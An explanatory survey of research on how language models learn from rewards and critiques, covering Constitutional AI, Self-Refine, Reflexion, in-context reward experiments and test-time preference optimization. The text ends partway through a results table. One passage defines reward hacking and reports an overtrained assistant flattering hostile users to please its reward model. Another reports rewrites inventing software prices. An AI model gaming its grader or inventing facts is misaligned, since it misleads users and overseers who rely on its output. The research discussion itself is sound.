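# How well language models use reward and critique signals, and what that means for self-improvement

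## Rewards, critiques and the loop that uses them

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its output depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that developers adjust in training, and its *prompt*, the text it receives before it starts. First attempts are often wrong or only passable, so people give the model feedback and ask it to try again. A programmer might run the model's code and paste in the error message, or an editor might mark up a draft and ask for a better one. Increasingly, the feedback comes from another model or from the same model.

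The signal a model receives about its output is usually a reward or a critique. A *reward*, or score, is a number, from any source, that rates an output. A *critique* is a written account of what is wrong or right with an output, often with advice. Coding assistants and the training of new models both use a loop of attempt, signal and revision. This loop is also the basis for the claim that a model able to judge and correct its own work could keep improving with little human help. How far that claim holds depends on how well models perform each step of the loop.

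### One wrong answer, four signals

Suppose a language model is given the school word problem "Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. How much money does she have left?" The model subtracts the price of only one bagel and answers $20, but the correct answer is $8. It might get back any of these four signals.

| Signal | What the model receives | What it can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Wrong." | The answer is not $20. |
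| Score | "2 out of 4." | Part of the solution earned credit, part did not. |
| Critique | "You subtracted the price of one bagel. She bought five, so find the total cost first." | Where the error lies and how to repair it. |
| Marked rubric | "Finds the total cost: 0 of 2. Subtracts correctly from $23: 1 of 1. Gives an amount in dollars: 1 of 1." | Which requirement failed, and how much the grader cares about it. |

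A verdict answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information. A score with five possible values carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. How much a bit helps depends on the task. A verdict of "wrong" reveals the answer to a true-or-false question, but here it rules out only $20. The score adds little on a first attempt and becomes more useful when there is a second attempt to compare with the first.

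A critique has no such low limit, but it can be wrong in more ways. It can identify the wrong line as the error or recommend a fix that makes things worse. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2024), describes the tradeoff between numbers, which fit easily into training procedures, and language, which can point to specific errors. A rubric states in advance what will be graded. Even a blank rubric would help with Olivia's bagels if the model saw it before the attempt, because it lists the step the model skipped. If one of its rows read "answers $8", it would be an answer key. Facts like this, which the critic has and the solver lacks, are called *privileged information*, and a critic can pass them on without anyone intending it.

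Pan and colleagues write the loop as three functions. A language model turns a question *x* into an output *y*, a critic turns *x* and *y* into feedback *c*, and a refiner turns *x*, *y* and *c* into a new output. With the critique above, the refiner computes 5 × 3 = 15 and 23 − 15 = 8. Some systems leave out the critic and ask for a revision without feedback.

### Who gives the signal

The *critic* writes the critique and the *judge* gives the score, and one model may do both. A *reward model* is a judge trained to give numerical scores, using records of which output people preferred in each of many pairs. A *verifier* is a check that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a unit test (a short program that runs code and compares the result with the expected one) or a comparison with a known answer.

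When researchers say a model learns from "its own" feedback, they may mean feedback *about* the model's output, such as a check against an answer key, or feedback *written by* the model. *Self-feedback* here means a critique written by the same model that produced the output, with no added information. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) classify correction by the source of its information. They distinguish correction based on self-feedback, which they call *intrinsic*, from correction with external tools or searches and correction with "oracle" information such as the right answer. They class the oracle case as unrealistic because a user who already had the answer would not need the model.

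### Three early loops

The modern versions of the loop date from December 2022 to March 2023. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without paying people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. When a prompt asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. They then asked it to criticise its answer under a written principle, drawn at random from a set of sixteen, and to rewrite the answer. In the rewrite, the model called the plan an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They ran four rounds of critique and rewriting on each of 182,831 prompts and trained a fresh model on the rewrites.

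In a further stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers, again guided by the principles. A reward model learned to score answers from those choices and from human choices about helpfulness. Its scores were then used in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Crowdworkers, who were told to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones, judged the resulting assistant more harmless than assistants trained on human labels for harm. The critiques mattered less than the method's description suggests, since large models' rewrites scored nearly as well without them. Bai and colleagues also found many of the critiques inaccurate or overstated.

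Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, dropped the training. One model drafts, criticises and redrafts, for up to four rounds, and the prompt keeps the whole history:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = M(*x*, *y*₀, *fb*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *fb*ₜ)

where *y*ₜ is the draft after *t* rounds and *fb*ₜ the critique of it. Worked examples in the prompt steer the critiques to be *specific*, pointing at a phrase to change, and *actionable*, naming a change to make. Given a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the model criticised it as slow and proposed the formula n(n+1)/2. Over seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the reported gain averaged about 20 percentage points. Much of it came from tasks where quality is a matter of preference: the preference rate for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%.

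On maths word problems the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT judged that everything looked good in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if all its objections were to wrong answers, it must have approved about three in four of the wrong answers.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, March 2023) also introduced a loop, this one for *agents*, models that take a series of actions in an environment. An actor makes an attempt, an evaluator scores it, and a third component turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson. The actor reads the last one to three lessons before it tries again. In a text-based household game, one agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp, went for the mug first and failed. It wrote a lesson to find the lamp first, and succeeded on the next trial. With such lessons, the agent completed 130 of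 134 household tasks over repeated trials. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, Reflexion scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it did worse than GPT-4 alone, 77.1% against 80.1%. The model wrote its own unit tests, and programs that passed them were still wrong about 16% of the time, against 1.4% on HumanEval. Both senses of "own feedback" occur in the same paper. On HotPotQA, a question-answering set, the model wrote the lessons itself, but they were based on a check of its answer against the correct one.

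All these figures belong to models several generations old. The loops themselves are still the standard designs.

### Four abilities

Each loop requires the model or its partners to do four things, and a model can be good at some and poor at others.

*Reading the signal* means working out what a score such as "2 out of 4", or a list of failed tests, implies about the attempt. Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion with parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% unaided. With test results but no written lessons, it still solved 60%, because the tests caught errors but its fixes did not reflect them. With both, it solved 68%. With lessons but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell when its code was already right and made harmful changes. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes deserve little weight.

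Models do not always act on the feedback they receive. *Seq@K* (2026), a study of repeated attempts under feedback, found that 48% of the revised programs from Qwen3 Coder Flash were exact copies of the attempt that had just failed. The share was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted unchanged code. Other revisions changed passages that the feedback had not questioned, so the same requirement failed five times in a row. Madaan and colleagues had earlier found that Vicuna-13B, a small model, often repeated its first output even when they gave it ready-made feedback.

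Self-Refine's weak point was producing a good signal. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in code optimisation and maths. The critique put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%, while in only 6% the critique was sound but the model applied it incorrectly. Later work often measures the ability to produce a good signal by the *generation-verification gap*, which is how much a model's outputs improve when researchers filter or reweight them by the model's own judgement. For example, if a model answers a maths problem ten times and then picks the answer it judges best, the gap is positive when its picks are right more often than its answers are on average.

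*Keeping the gain* means retaining an improvement after the conversation ends. A model that reaches the correct answer of $8 after feedback may still subtract the price of only one bagel in a later conversation.

### The prompt and the weights

Self-Refine and Reflexion work entirely *in-context*, adding text to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Reflexion's memory carries a lesson from one trial to the next only while the software keeps inserting it into the prompt. Constitutional AI uses an in-context loop to generate training data and then trains the model on it, so the new behaviour appears without any critique in the prompt.

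*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a survey built on this difference. Shinn and colleagues used "verbal reinforcement" for agents that write lessons to themselves; the survey extends the term to any method in which feedback in words shapes an agent's outputs, its training or the definition of its task. It sorts methods by when the language takes effect. For example, when a coding agent works on a bug report, the report defines the goal before the work begins. During the work, error messages from failed tests guide the next patch but don't change the model. Developers may later train the model on the successful and failed attempts, and the same error messages then affect every future task.

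Training usually discards some of the words in a critique. Tayal and colleagues order the methods from those that train on whole critiques to those that reduce a judgement to one number. They warn that a model trained on whole critiques may also learn to follow bad ones.

*In-context reinforcement learning* is the claim that a model with fixed weights improves by reading its past attempts and their rewards in the prompt. *Self-distillation* means training a model to produce, without feedback, the outputs it produces when shown feedback.

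### What a gain has to beat

Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts is right is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If someone with the answer key stops the loop at the first right answer, measured accuracy nearly doubles without any critique. Any claim about feedback therefore needs a *repeated-attempt baseline*, which measures how much the model gains by trying again without a critique.

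*DeFAb* (2026), which is about forming scientific hypotheses, plans a controlled version of this comparison. Each run makes one proposal and revises it once. One group of runs revises with a verifier's account of what the proposal implies, and the other revises without it. Both groups have the same prompt style, limits and rule for choosing the final answer. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) reports results from a similar comparison over ten attempts. Compared with unguided revision, self-feedback changed final accuracy by between −1.2 and +8.7 points, depending on the task, while feedback from the best available teacher model added 9.2 to 16.6 points.

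*Self-Refine* reports figures that allow a rough check of the same kind. On inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 at first, 48.0 when it revised with no feedback, and 56.4 with the full loop, so over two fifths of the gain needed no critique. But in the HotPotQA experiments of Shinn and colleagues, agents that only tried again solved none of the questions they had first failed.

The measured gain from revision also depends on how the first draft was produced. Kamoi and colleagues point out that if a system can search the web only while revising, the improvement may come from the search, which could have helped the first draft too.

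The other comparison is with a measure of quality from outside the loop. Olivia's change can be checked against the known answer. For a dialogue reply or a refusal, researchers rely on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as a judge's score. Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge on some tasks and reported 68% to 82% agreement with human preferences. Those preferences were the authors' own, recorded without knowing which method had produced each output. If the same judge steers the revisions and grades the result, a higher grade may reflect only a better fit to that judge.

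*Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays level or falls. Bai and colleagues saw a mild form when they trained an assistant too long against their reward model, and it began to tell people who had sent it hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". *Reward-seeking* describes a model's motive, which is to choose an action because it believes a grader will reward it. Either can occur without the other. A reward-seeking model isn't hacking when the grader rewards what people want, and a model can produce an output that fools its grader without having any belief about being graded.

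## Learning from a score placed in the prompt

In the simplest version of the loop, which has no critic, a model makes an attempt, gets a numerical score, and tries again with both the attempt and the score in its prompt. Earlier work on in-context reinforcement learning mostly used small networks trained from scratch for games or robot control. General-purpose language models have not had this training, and two recent papers reach different conclusions about whether they can learn from the scores while their weights stay fixed.

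### Fifty attempts at the Game of 24

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that language models can learn from a score placed in the prompt. In their procedure, the prompt contains the task, a short instruction, and every earlier attempt with its score after the word "Reward". The model answers, a reward function scores the answer, and the software adds both to the prompt for the next round. The instruction is either to give an answer completely different from all earlier attempts (exploration) or to give one that will score higher (exploitation). One version of the procedure alternates between the two instructions, and another lets the model choose.

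The clearest example is the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic, using each number once. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one attempt was 9 + 10 = 19, 19 − 13 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10. The three steps scored 3, 3 and 0. A model that uses those scores correctly can keep the first two steps and change only the last, to 6 × 4 = 24.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, both played the game and assigned the scores. Using a separate prompt and no answer key, it rated each step 3 if 24 was surely still reachable, 1 if likely and 0 if impossible. Within 50 rounds, it had found a correct solution to 90% of the 100 problems. Fifty independent attempts at each problem, with the true answer used to pick the best, solved 49%. The comparison is fair because both figures count the best attempt so far.

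ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, supplies its own rewards when an agent completes a subgoal. There GPT-4.1 mini gained less:

| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, best score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, best one kept | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Past attempts with scores, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |

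In a creative writing task, GPT-4.1 had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with one of four unrelated sentences, and it again scored its own drafts. A separate language model judge preferred the final drafts to Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons, to Self-Refine's in 86%, and to the best of 50 independent drafts in 94%. These win rates are weaker evidence than the arithmetic results because they rely on a language model's judgment.

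Song and colleagues also tested several openly available models on competition mathematics. With their method, Qwen3-32B went from 9% to 33% on problems from the Harvard–MIT tournament, compared with 23% for Reflexion. The reward model in these runs could compare each answer with the correct one, so the results don't show a model improving on its own judgement. When Qwen3-32B was free to reason at length, Self-Refine scored higher than their method on another competition, the AIME, by 83% to 80%.

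### Evidence that the number matters

A model might beat independent attempts just because the prompt shows what it has already tried, rather than because it learned from the scores. To test this, Song and colleagues reran the procedure with every reward set to zero, with only the last three attempts kept, with the instruction removed, or with a request for a different answer each time and no reward shown. Performance fell when the reward was absent and when the history was short. Always asking for a higher score worked about as well as the full method.

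These controls are sensible but incomplete. Setting every score to zero gives the model false information that all its attempts were worthless, which might itself do harm. The run that only asked for different answers removed the reward but also changed the instruction. The performance tests never used flipped or random scores, which would look like normal feedback but carry false or useless information.

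In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers given their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. The reward was ROUGE recall, which here measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the generated one. Over 200 rounds the score reached 0.59, compared with 0.46 for Reflexion and 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts. This is good evidence that search alone does not explain the improvement. But recall does not penalise extra words, so longer abstracts could account for some of the rise. This experiment also had no run with false scores.

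Song and colleagues also examined the *attention heads* in Qwen3-32B, the components that control how much each piece of earlier text influences what comes next. They labelled past attempts at random with a reward of 1 or 10 and measured how much attention each head paid to them. Attention varied with the label to a statistically significant degree in 597 of 2,048 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Since the labels were random, the heads must have been responding to the number itself and not to the quality of the writing. This shows that the reward affects the model's processing, but not that it improves the next attempt.

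### The same loop with false scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran the missing test on a similar loop. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of unit tests a program passes. Their main model, the small open Qwen-3.5-9B, made 50 attempts at each coding problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. Each coding prompt showed at most ten past attempts.

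The experiment had four versions, which gave the model true rewards, flipped rewards, random rewards, or past attempts with no rewards. Flipping replaces a reward *r* with *r*max − *r* + *r*min, so a program that passed 80% of its tests appears with a score of 0.2. If the model learned from rewards as a reinforcement learner does, flipping them should teach it to write worse programs.

With true rewards, the model clearly beat independent attempts on all three benchmarks, which reproduces the basic effect. With flipped rewards, it still did much better than independent attempts, and on the coding sets it did only slightly worse than with true rewards. Random rewards and no rewards gave nearly the same curve as true rewards.

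The effect of true rewards is less certain than the curves suggest. Kwon and colleagues compared final scores on 40 tasks per benchmark and found no significant difference between true rewards and either random or missing ones. On HumanEval+, however, true rewards scored 3.7 percentage points higher than no rewards, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.0. This does not rule out a 13-point advantage, which would matter to anyone building a coding agent. Kwon and colleagues describe the results as a failure to find a difference and don't claim to have proved that the effect is zero.

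In this first experiment, the model wrote new attempts into the prompt as it went, so the versions could differ in their attempts as well as their rewards. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which every version showed the same five attempts and only the rewards differed. They tested six models on 30 problems from each coding set, for a total of 360 task-model pairs. They called a pair *reward-sensitive* if true rewards led to better results than independent attempts, flipped rewards and random rewards. Only 14 pairs (3.9%) qualified. In another 133, true rewards beat independent attempts but not both flipped and random rewards. The remaining 213 did not improve on independent attempts.

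The 3.9% figure is less conclusive than it looks. Rewards can explain an improvement only in the 147 pairs that improved, and the 14 reward-sensitive pairs are 9.5% of those. The definition also counts every tie as insensitive, including cases where the model passes all the tests whatever labels it is given. If rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would come first out of three by luck in about a third of the 147 pairs, or 49. A count as low as 14 suggests that ties were common and that many of the problems could not have revealed an effect. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same categories to the first experiment, reward-sensitive tasks made up half of the improvements on MBPP+, but luck alone would produce a fair number of those.

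### How strongly a model copies what it sees

The more informative part of the paper measures what the model does with each past attempt. A reinforcement learner should repeat its good attempts and avoid its bad ones. A model that mainly imitates its prompt should become more likely to repeat any attempt it sees. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts in the prompt and calculated how much the presence of one of them, τ*, raised the model's probability of writing it again:

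ΔLOO(τ*) = log π(τ* | *q*, *m*, *M*) − log π(τ* | *q*, *m*, *M* without τ*)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to writing τ*, *q* is the task, *m* is the instruction and *M* is the set of ten attempts. "LOO" stands for "leave one out". The log-probabilities are averages per token (a word or part of a word). The researchers also generated 500 programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as the target attempt.

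| What the prompt contains | ΔLOO, worst attempt | ΔLOO, best attempt | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| True rewards, except the target's is flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Showing the worst attempt without a reward raises its log-probability by 0.416 per token, which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on average (*e*^0.416 ≈ 1.52). The increase is 0.360 when the attempt has its true, low reward attached and 0.474 when it has a false, high one. The false reward's effect of 0.058 is the largest shift in the table relative to showing no rewards, yet it is only about 14% of the 0.416 increase. So the model responds to rewards in the right direction, but weakly compared with its response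 to seeing the attempt at all.

The 14% depends on which conditions are compared, however. Between a true low reward and a false high one, the worst attempt's figure moves by 0.114, or 27% of 0.416. For the best attempt, the reward affected behaviour more than exposure did. Showing the attempt without a reward raised its repetition rate by 0.7 percentage points, from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding the true reward raised it by another 1.2 points. These differences are small, and a second table in the paper gives somewhat different rates for some conditions, so neither reading deserves too much weight.

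Other changes to the prompt made a much bigger difference. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list, with the same reward attached, raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Adding five more copies of it raised the rate to 22.8%. Position barely affected how often the model repeated the worst attempt, so recency seems to increase repetition more for programs the model was already inclined to write.

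Telling the model not to copy earlier attempts barely reduced copying. When the prompt contained no attempts, 16.3% of the model's programs matched one of the ten by chance, compared with 30.5% when it included the attempts and their true rewards. Setting every reward to zero lowered this only to about 27%, and telling the model not to imitate failures and to try a meaningfully different direction left it at about 30%. Replacing the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, as in Reflexion, lowered it to about 12%.

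*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar problem in small models that call software tools. In all six models tested, a record of a failed call and its error message made the model more likely to write the same call again. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, it reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the prompt. The models could sometimes interpret the error message, but the tendency to copy was stronger. This may also help explain the unchanged resubmissions that *Seq@K* found in some coding models, since its prompts include every earlier attempt by default.

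Even broken attempts seem to work as well as intact ones. Kwon and colleagues shuffled the lines of past programs, spliced lines from different programs together, or inserted a random token that caused a syntax error. On MBPP+, average reward stayed between 0.242 and 0.251, compared with 0.245 for the original programs. Replacing them with attempts at a different task lowered the average to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model uses the surface form of relevant attempts more than their meaning. But this comparison has no run with an empty history, so it does not show how much the damaged programs helped, and the low score could mean that irrelevant programs do harm.

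### An older result about labels

The pattern resembles a well-known finding about *few-shot prompts*, which show a model several solved examples before a new question. A prompt for classifying film reviews might contain 16 reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative". One would expect the model to learn the task from how the reviews and labels are paired.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. Across 12 models and 26 datasets, performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Swapping the example texts for unrelated ones often lowered performance far more, by 3 to 16 points. The models could already do tasks such as recognizing a positive review, so the examples helped mainly by showing the kind of text,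 the available labels and the format.

Kwon and colleagues think a reward in the prompt works much like one of these labels. They see the loop as ordinary learning from examples with a number attached, and they think calling it reinforcement learning misleads people who design agents.

Later work on labels suggests that this conclusion may not hold for every model. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models examples with flipped labels. A model that follows such examples should score below chance against the true answers. The larger models did, while small models mostly kept to what they had learned in pretraining. GPT-3 models fell to chance but not below it. Small models gave similar results in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), where their predictions on two sets of film reviews matched the flipped labels only about 52% of the time, which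 is close to guessing. If rewards behave like labels, larger models may use them better too.

### Why the two papers may disagree

Model size is the main limitation of Kwon and colleagues' study, as they acknowledge. Their open models have 4 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), their commercial models are mid-range products such as GPT-5-mini, and they tested no model known to exceed 100 billion parameters. Song and colleagues got their most striking result from GPT-4.1, but they also used smaller models, including GPT-4.1 mini and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Size therefore can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results unless the ability to learn from a score appears somewhere between 9 and 32 billion parameters.

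The rewards also differed. In the Game of 24, the model got a score for each step, which showed where an attempt had gone wrong. In the coding experiments, it got one score for a whole program. The per-step scores are closer to a terse critique, so a model may be able to do more with them.

The coding prompts asked for code only. When Kwon and colleagues let the model first write a short thought about the past attempts, it repeated the best one in 5.7% of programs, up from 3.0%, and the worst in 1.3%, down from 2.5%. This suggests that a model is better at telling good attempts from bad ones when it can reason before answering. However, Kwon and colleagues report the result in an appendix without emphasizing it, and they did no matching run without rewards.

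Both papers test models on ScienceWorld, and their results there are hard to reconcile. Song and colleagues report worse performance without rewards, while Kwon and colleagues report no detectable difference. The experiments used different models and instructions, and Kwon and colleagues' estimate is imprecise. Running the Game of 24 on GPT-4.1 with flipped scores would be inexpensive and would do much to resolve the conflict. Until then, the evidence suggests only that models read rewards in their prompts, that small and mid-range models gain little from them on coding tasks, and that larger models may gain more when the rewards are detailed.

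*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) retrieves questions similar to the one the model has to answer. The model answers each of these eight times, and the most common answer stands in for the correct one. The model then receives a message stating whether each of its answers agreed with the majority, and writes feedback on its own work. After up to ten such questions, it answers the original one, again by majority vote. On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 7.9% to 18.8%.

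The majority answer is often wrong on hard problems, but the reward can still be right. Suppose the correct answer is 204, the majority answer is 113 and one attempt gives 70. The attempt doesn't match the majority, so the reward message correctly marks it wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 17% of questions, yet 72% of the reward messages were accurate. Jiang and colleagues call this a "lucky reward". It happens mainly when an attempt is marked wrong, because an attempt that matches a wrong majority is marked correct.

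The experiments also included false messages. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 70% and 71.5% with real messages and mostly below 69% with false ones, and the gap was wider on medical questions. Even with false messages, the model did better than it did unaided. So the content of the reward mattered somewhat, but much of the benefit came from other parts of the procedure, such as the related questions, the written feedback and the vote.

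This is largely consistent with Kwon and colleagues' account. *TR-ICRL* adds written feedback to the raw history, and its models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it can't answer the objection about size. As with long raw histories, performance dropped in the later rounds, and Qwen3-8B fell below its starting accuracy on one set of competition problems after six rounds and again after ten.

The best evidence that a language model can learn from rewards alone comes from a simpler setting, in which the model picks one label for a message and is told only whether it was right. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) used label names with no meaning of their own, so prior knowledge could not reveal the answer. With a Llama model, the naive procedure did not improve accuracy on Banking77, a set of customer queries to a bank, which began at 2.0% and ended at 1.8%. A modified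 procedure reached 58.4%, against an estimated ceiling of 78.0%. A model can therefore learn something new from rewards, but much depends on how the software presents the past attempts.

Someone building an agent may benefit more from using a score to choose what goes into the prompt than from showing the score to the model. Kwon and colleagues found that a history of the highest-scoring attempts worked better than one of the lowest-scoring. They also tried replacing the numbers in ScienceWorld with four verdicts: "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". True verdicts worked about as well as true numbers. Flipped verdicts noticeably hurt performance, whereas flipped numbers had made no clear difference, so the model was using the words more than it had used the numbers.

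## Turning a reward model's scores into written advice

*Test-time preference optimization* (TPO) goes further and keeps the scores out of the prompt. A reward model scores several responses to the same question. The language model then explains in writing why the highest-scoring response is better than the lowest-scoring one, turns its explanation into instructions, and follows them.

*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents its method, TPO, as an alternative to preference training, in which developers adjust a model's weights to favour responses that people, or a reward model standing in for them, prefer. TPO leaves the weights unchanged and works only at "test time", while the model is answering a question.

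### One round, step by step

Call the question *x*, the language model M and the reward model R. With the default settings, the procedure runs as follows.

1. M writes five responses to *x*. R scores each one, and the software stores the responses with their scores.
2. The software picks the stored response with the highest score, *v* (the "chosen" response), and the one with the lowest, *v̂* (the "rejected" response).
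3. M compares the two and explains why one won and the other lost.
4. M turns the explanation into instructions for improving *v*.
5. M writes five new responses that follow the instructions. R scores them, and the software adds them to the store.
6. The next round starts again at step 2. After the last round, the software returns the highest-scoring response in the store, whichever round it came from.

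Steps 3 to 5 are three prompts to the same model:

*L* = M(*P*loss(*x*, *v*, *v̂*))

*G* = M(*P*grad(*L*))

*v*ⱼ = M(*P*update(*G*)), for *j* = 1, …, 5

Each *P* is a template that the software fills with the text in brackets. *L* is the explanation, which Li and colleagues call a "textual loss". *G* is the set of instructions, which they call a "textual gradient" and write as ∂*L*/∂*v*. Most of their tests use two rounds, which produce 15 responses and take 19 calls to the model.

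One example starts from the question "How do you get water in the desert?" The chosen response described five methods: wells, rainwater, natural sources such as springs, desalination and fog harvesting. The rejected response was a single sentence that suggested digging a hole or collecting morning dew. In its explanation, the model called the chosen response comprehensive and practical and the rejected one oversimplified. It then wrote four instructions for improving the chosen response: add real examples, discuss the limitations of each method, offer more tips, and cite sources.

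The rewrite kept the five methods and added a place or a people to each, such as the Bedouin and their wells or fog harvesting in the Atacama. It cited no sources and discussed no new limitations. Its extra tips included water-efficient appliances, which would do little to help someone find water in a desert.

No step in the loop checks whether the added facts are true. In another example, about animation software, the model was instructed to include prices. It had no way to look them up, but its rewrite gave prices for all seven programs on its list.

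### What the model knows about the scores

The first prompt, which Li and colleagues print in an appendix, contains the question, a response labelled "rejected", a response labelled "chosen", and a request to explain the outcome step by step. It contains no scores. In their diagram of the method, four responses to a question about robotics courses score −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. The model receives the first and third without their scores, and it would have received the same prompt if they had scored −0.4 and −0.3. Because the prompt already includes both texts, the labels add at most one bit of information, namely which text won.

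A reward model outputs only a number, so the explanation is a guess at what produced the score. In the desert example, the winning response was more complete, many times longer, and included a numbered list. Any of these could have raised its score, and the model would probably have written the same explanation whichever it was. Li and colleagues describe the written feedback as interpretable. It does show what advice the model was following, but it is poor evidence of what the reward model rewards.

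A wrong guess need not spoil the result, because the reward model also scores the rewrites. If the advice is bad, the new responses score poorly and the software never returns them. Advice can also raise the score for a reason other than the stated one. If a reward model favours length, "add real examples" will raise the score by making the response longer, whether or not the examples are useful.

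A weak first draft stays in the store, so the rejected response in the second round is often the same one as in the first. The model then compares an improved response with one it has already surpassed, and has less to learn from the difference. This may be one reason the first round produced the largest gain in the larger models that Li and colleagues tested.

Swapping the two labels would show how much the model relies on them. If the rewrites scored just as well when the model was asked to explain why the lower-scoring response was better, the reward model's scores would be contributing little to the advice. Li and colleagues don't report this test.

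### Gradients as a metaphor

The prompts for steps 4 and 5 come from Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, a software framework for improving texts through written feedback. In ordinary training, a gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, which gives the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as that weight changes. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

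θ ← θ − α∇*L*(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, *L* for the error and α for the step size. TextGrad replaces the weights with a text and the gradient with a written criticism. It can also pass criticism backwards, imitating the chain rule of calculus. A model criticises an answer, then uses that criticism to work out what was wrong with the prompt that produced it.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this a metaphor and apply it to two jobs. *Prompt optimization* looks for a reusable instruction that helps with many questions. *Instance optimization* improves one answer to one question. Instance optimization raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of very hard science questions from 51% to 55%. On hard programming problems it reached 36%, compared with 31% for Reflexion and 23% for GPT-4o alone. TPO is instance optimization with a reward model added.

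A numerical gradient guarantees that a small enough step will reduce the error. Written advice has no such guarantee and no defined step size. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written advice at least behaves like a gradient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved a bare instruction over ten rounds, using feedback on three questions per round. In some runs, the researchers told the model that a false answer was the correct one. If the feedback worked like a gradient, these runs should have produced worse prompts.

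The researchers found no significant drop in accuracy on any of their three sets of questions, which covered science, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. Leaving out the correct answers altogether did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles. They think the most likely explanation is that the optimised prompts mainly gain general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid concluding "unknown", which doesn't depend on the answer to any one question. Their main comparisons had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a smaller one.

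These results don't transfer directly to TPO. In prompt optimization, the model that writes the feedback typically sees the true answer, as *STEVE* (2026) describes, and the resulting prompt has to work on new questions. In TPO, the model has only a preference between two responses, and its advice has to work only once. But the study shows that this kind of loop can improve its output without using much of the feedback's intended content, which makes the missing swapped-label run more important.

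### What two rounds achieved

Li and colleagues ran their main test on Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on example responses but given no preference training. For comparison, they gave a copy of it preference training with the same reward model (the second column of figures below). In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, a language model judge compares each response to a user request with one from a reference model. HH-RLHF uses a set of conversations to test helpfulness and harmlessness. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones that sound dangerous.

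| Measure | What decides the score | Untreated model | After preference training | TPO, 2 rounds of 5 | TPO, 5 rounds of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, win rate | Language model judge | 44.1% | 50.4% | 69.7% | 77.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | Language model judge | 16.8% | 23.1% | 40.5% | 55.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Same judge, adjusted for length | 27.8% | 32.3% | 33.0% | 37.8% |
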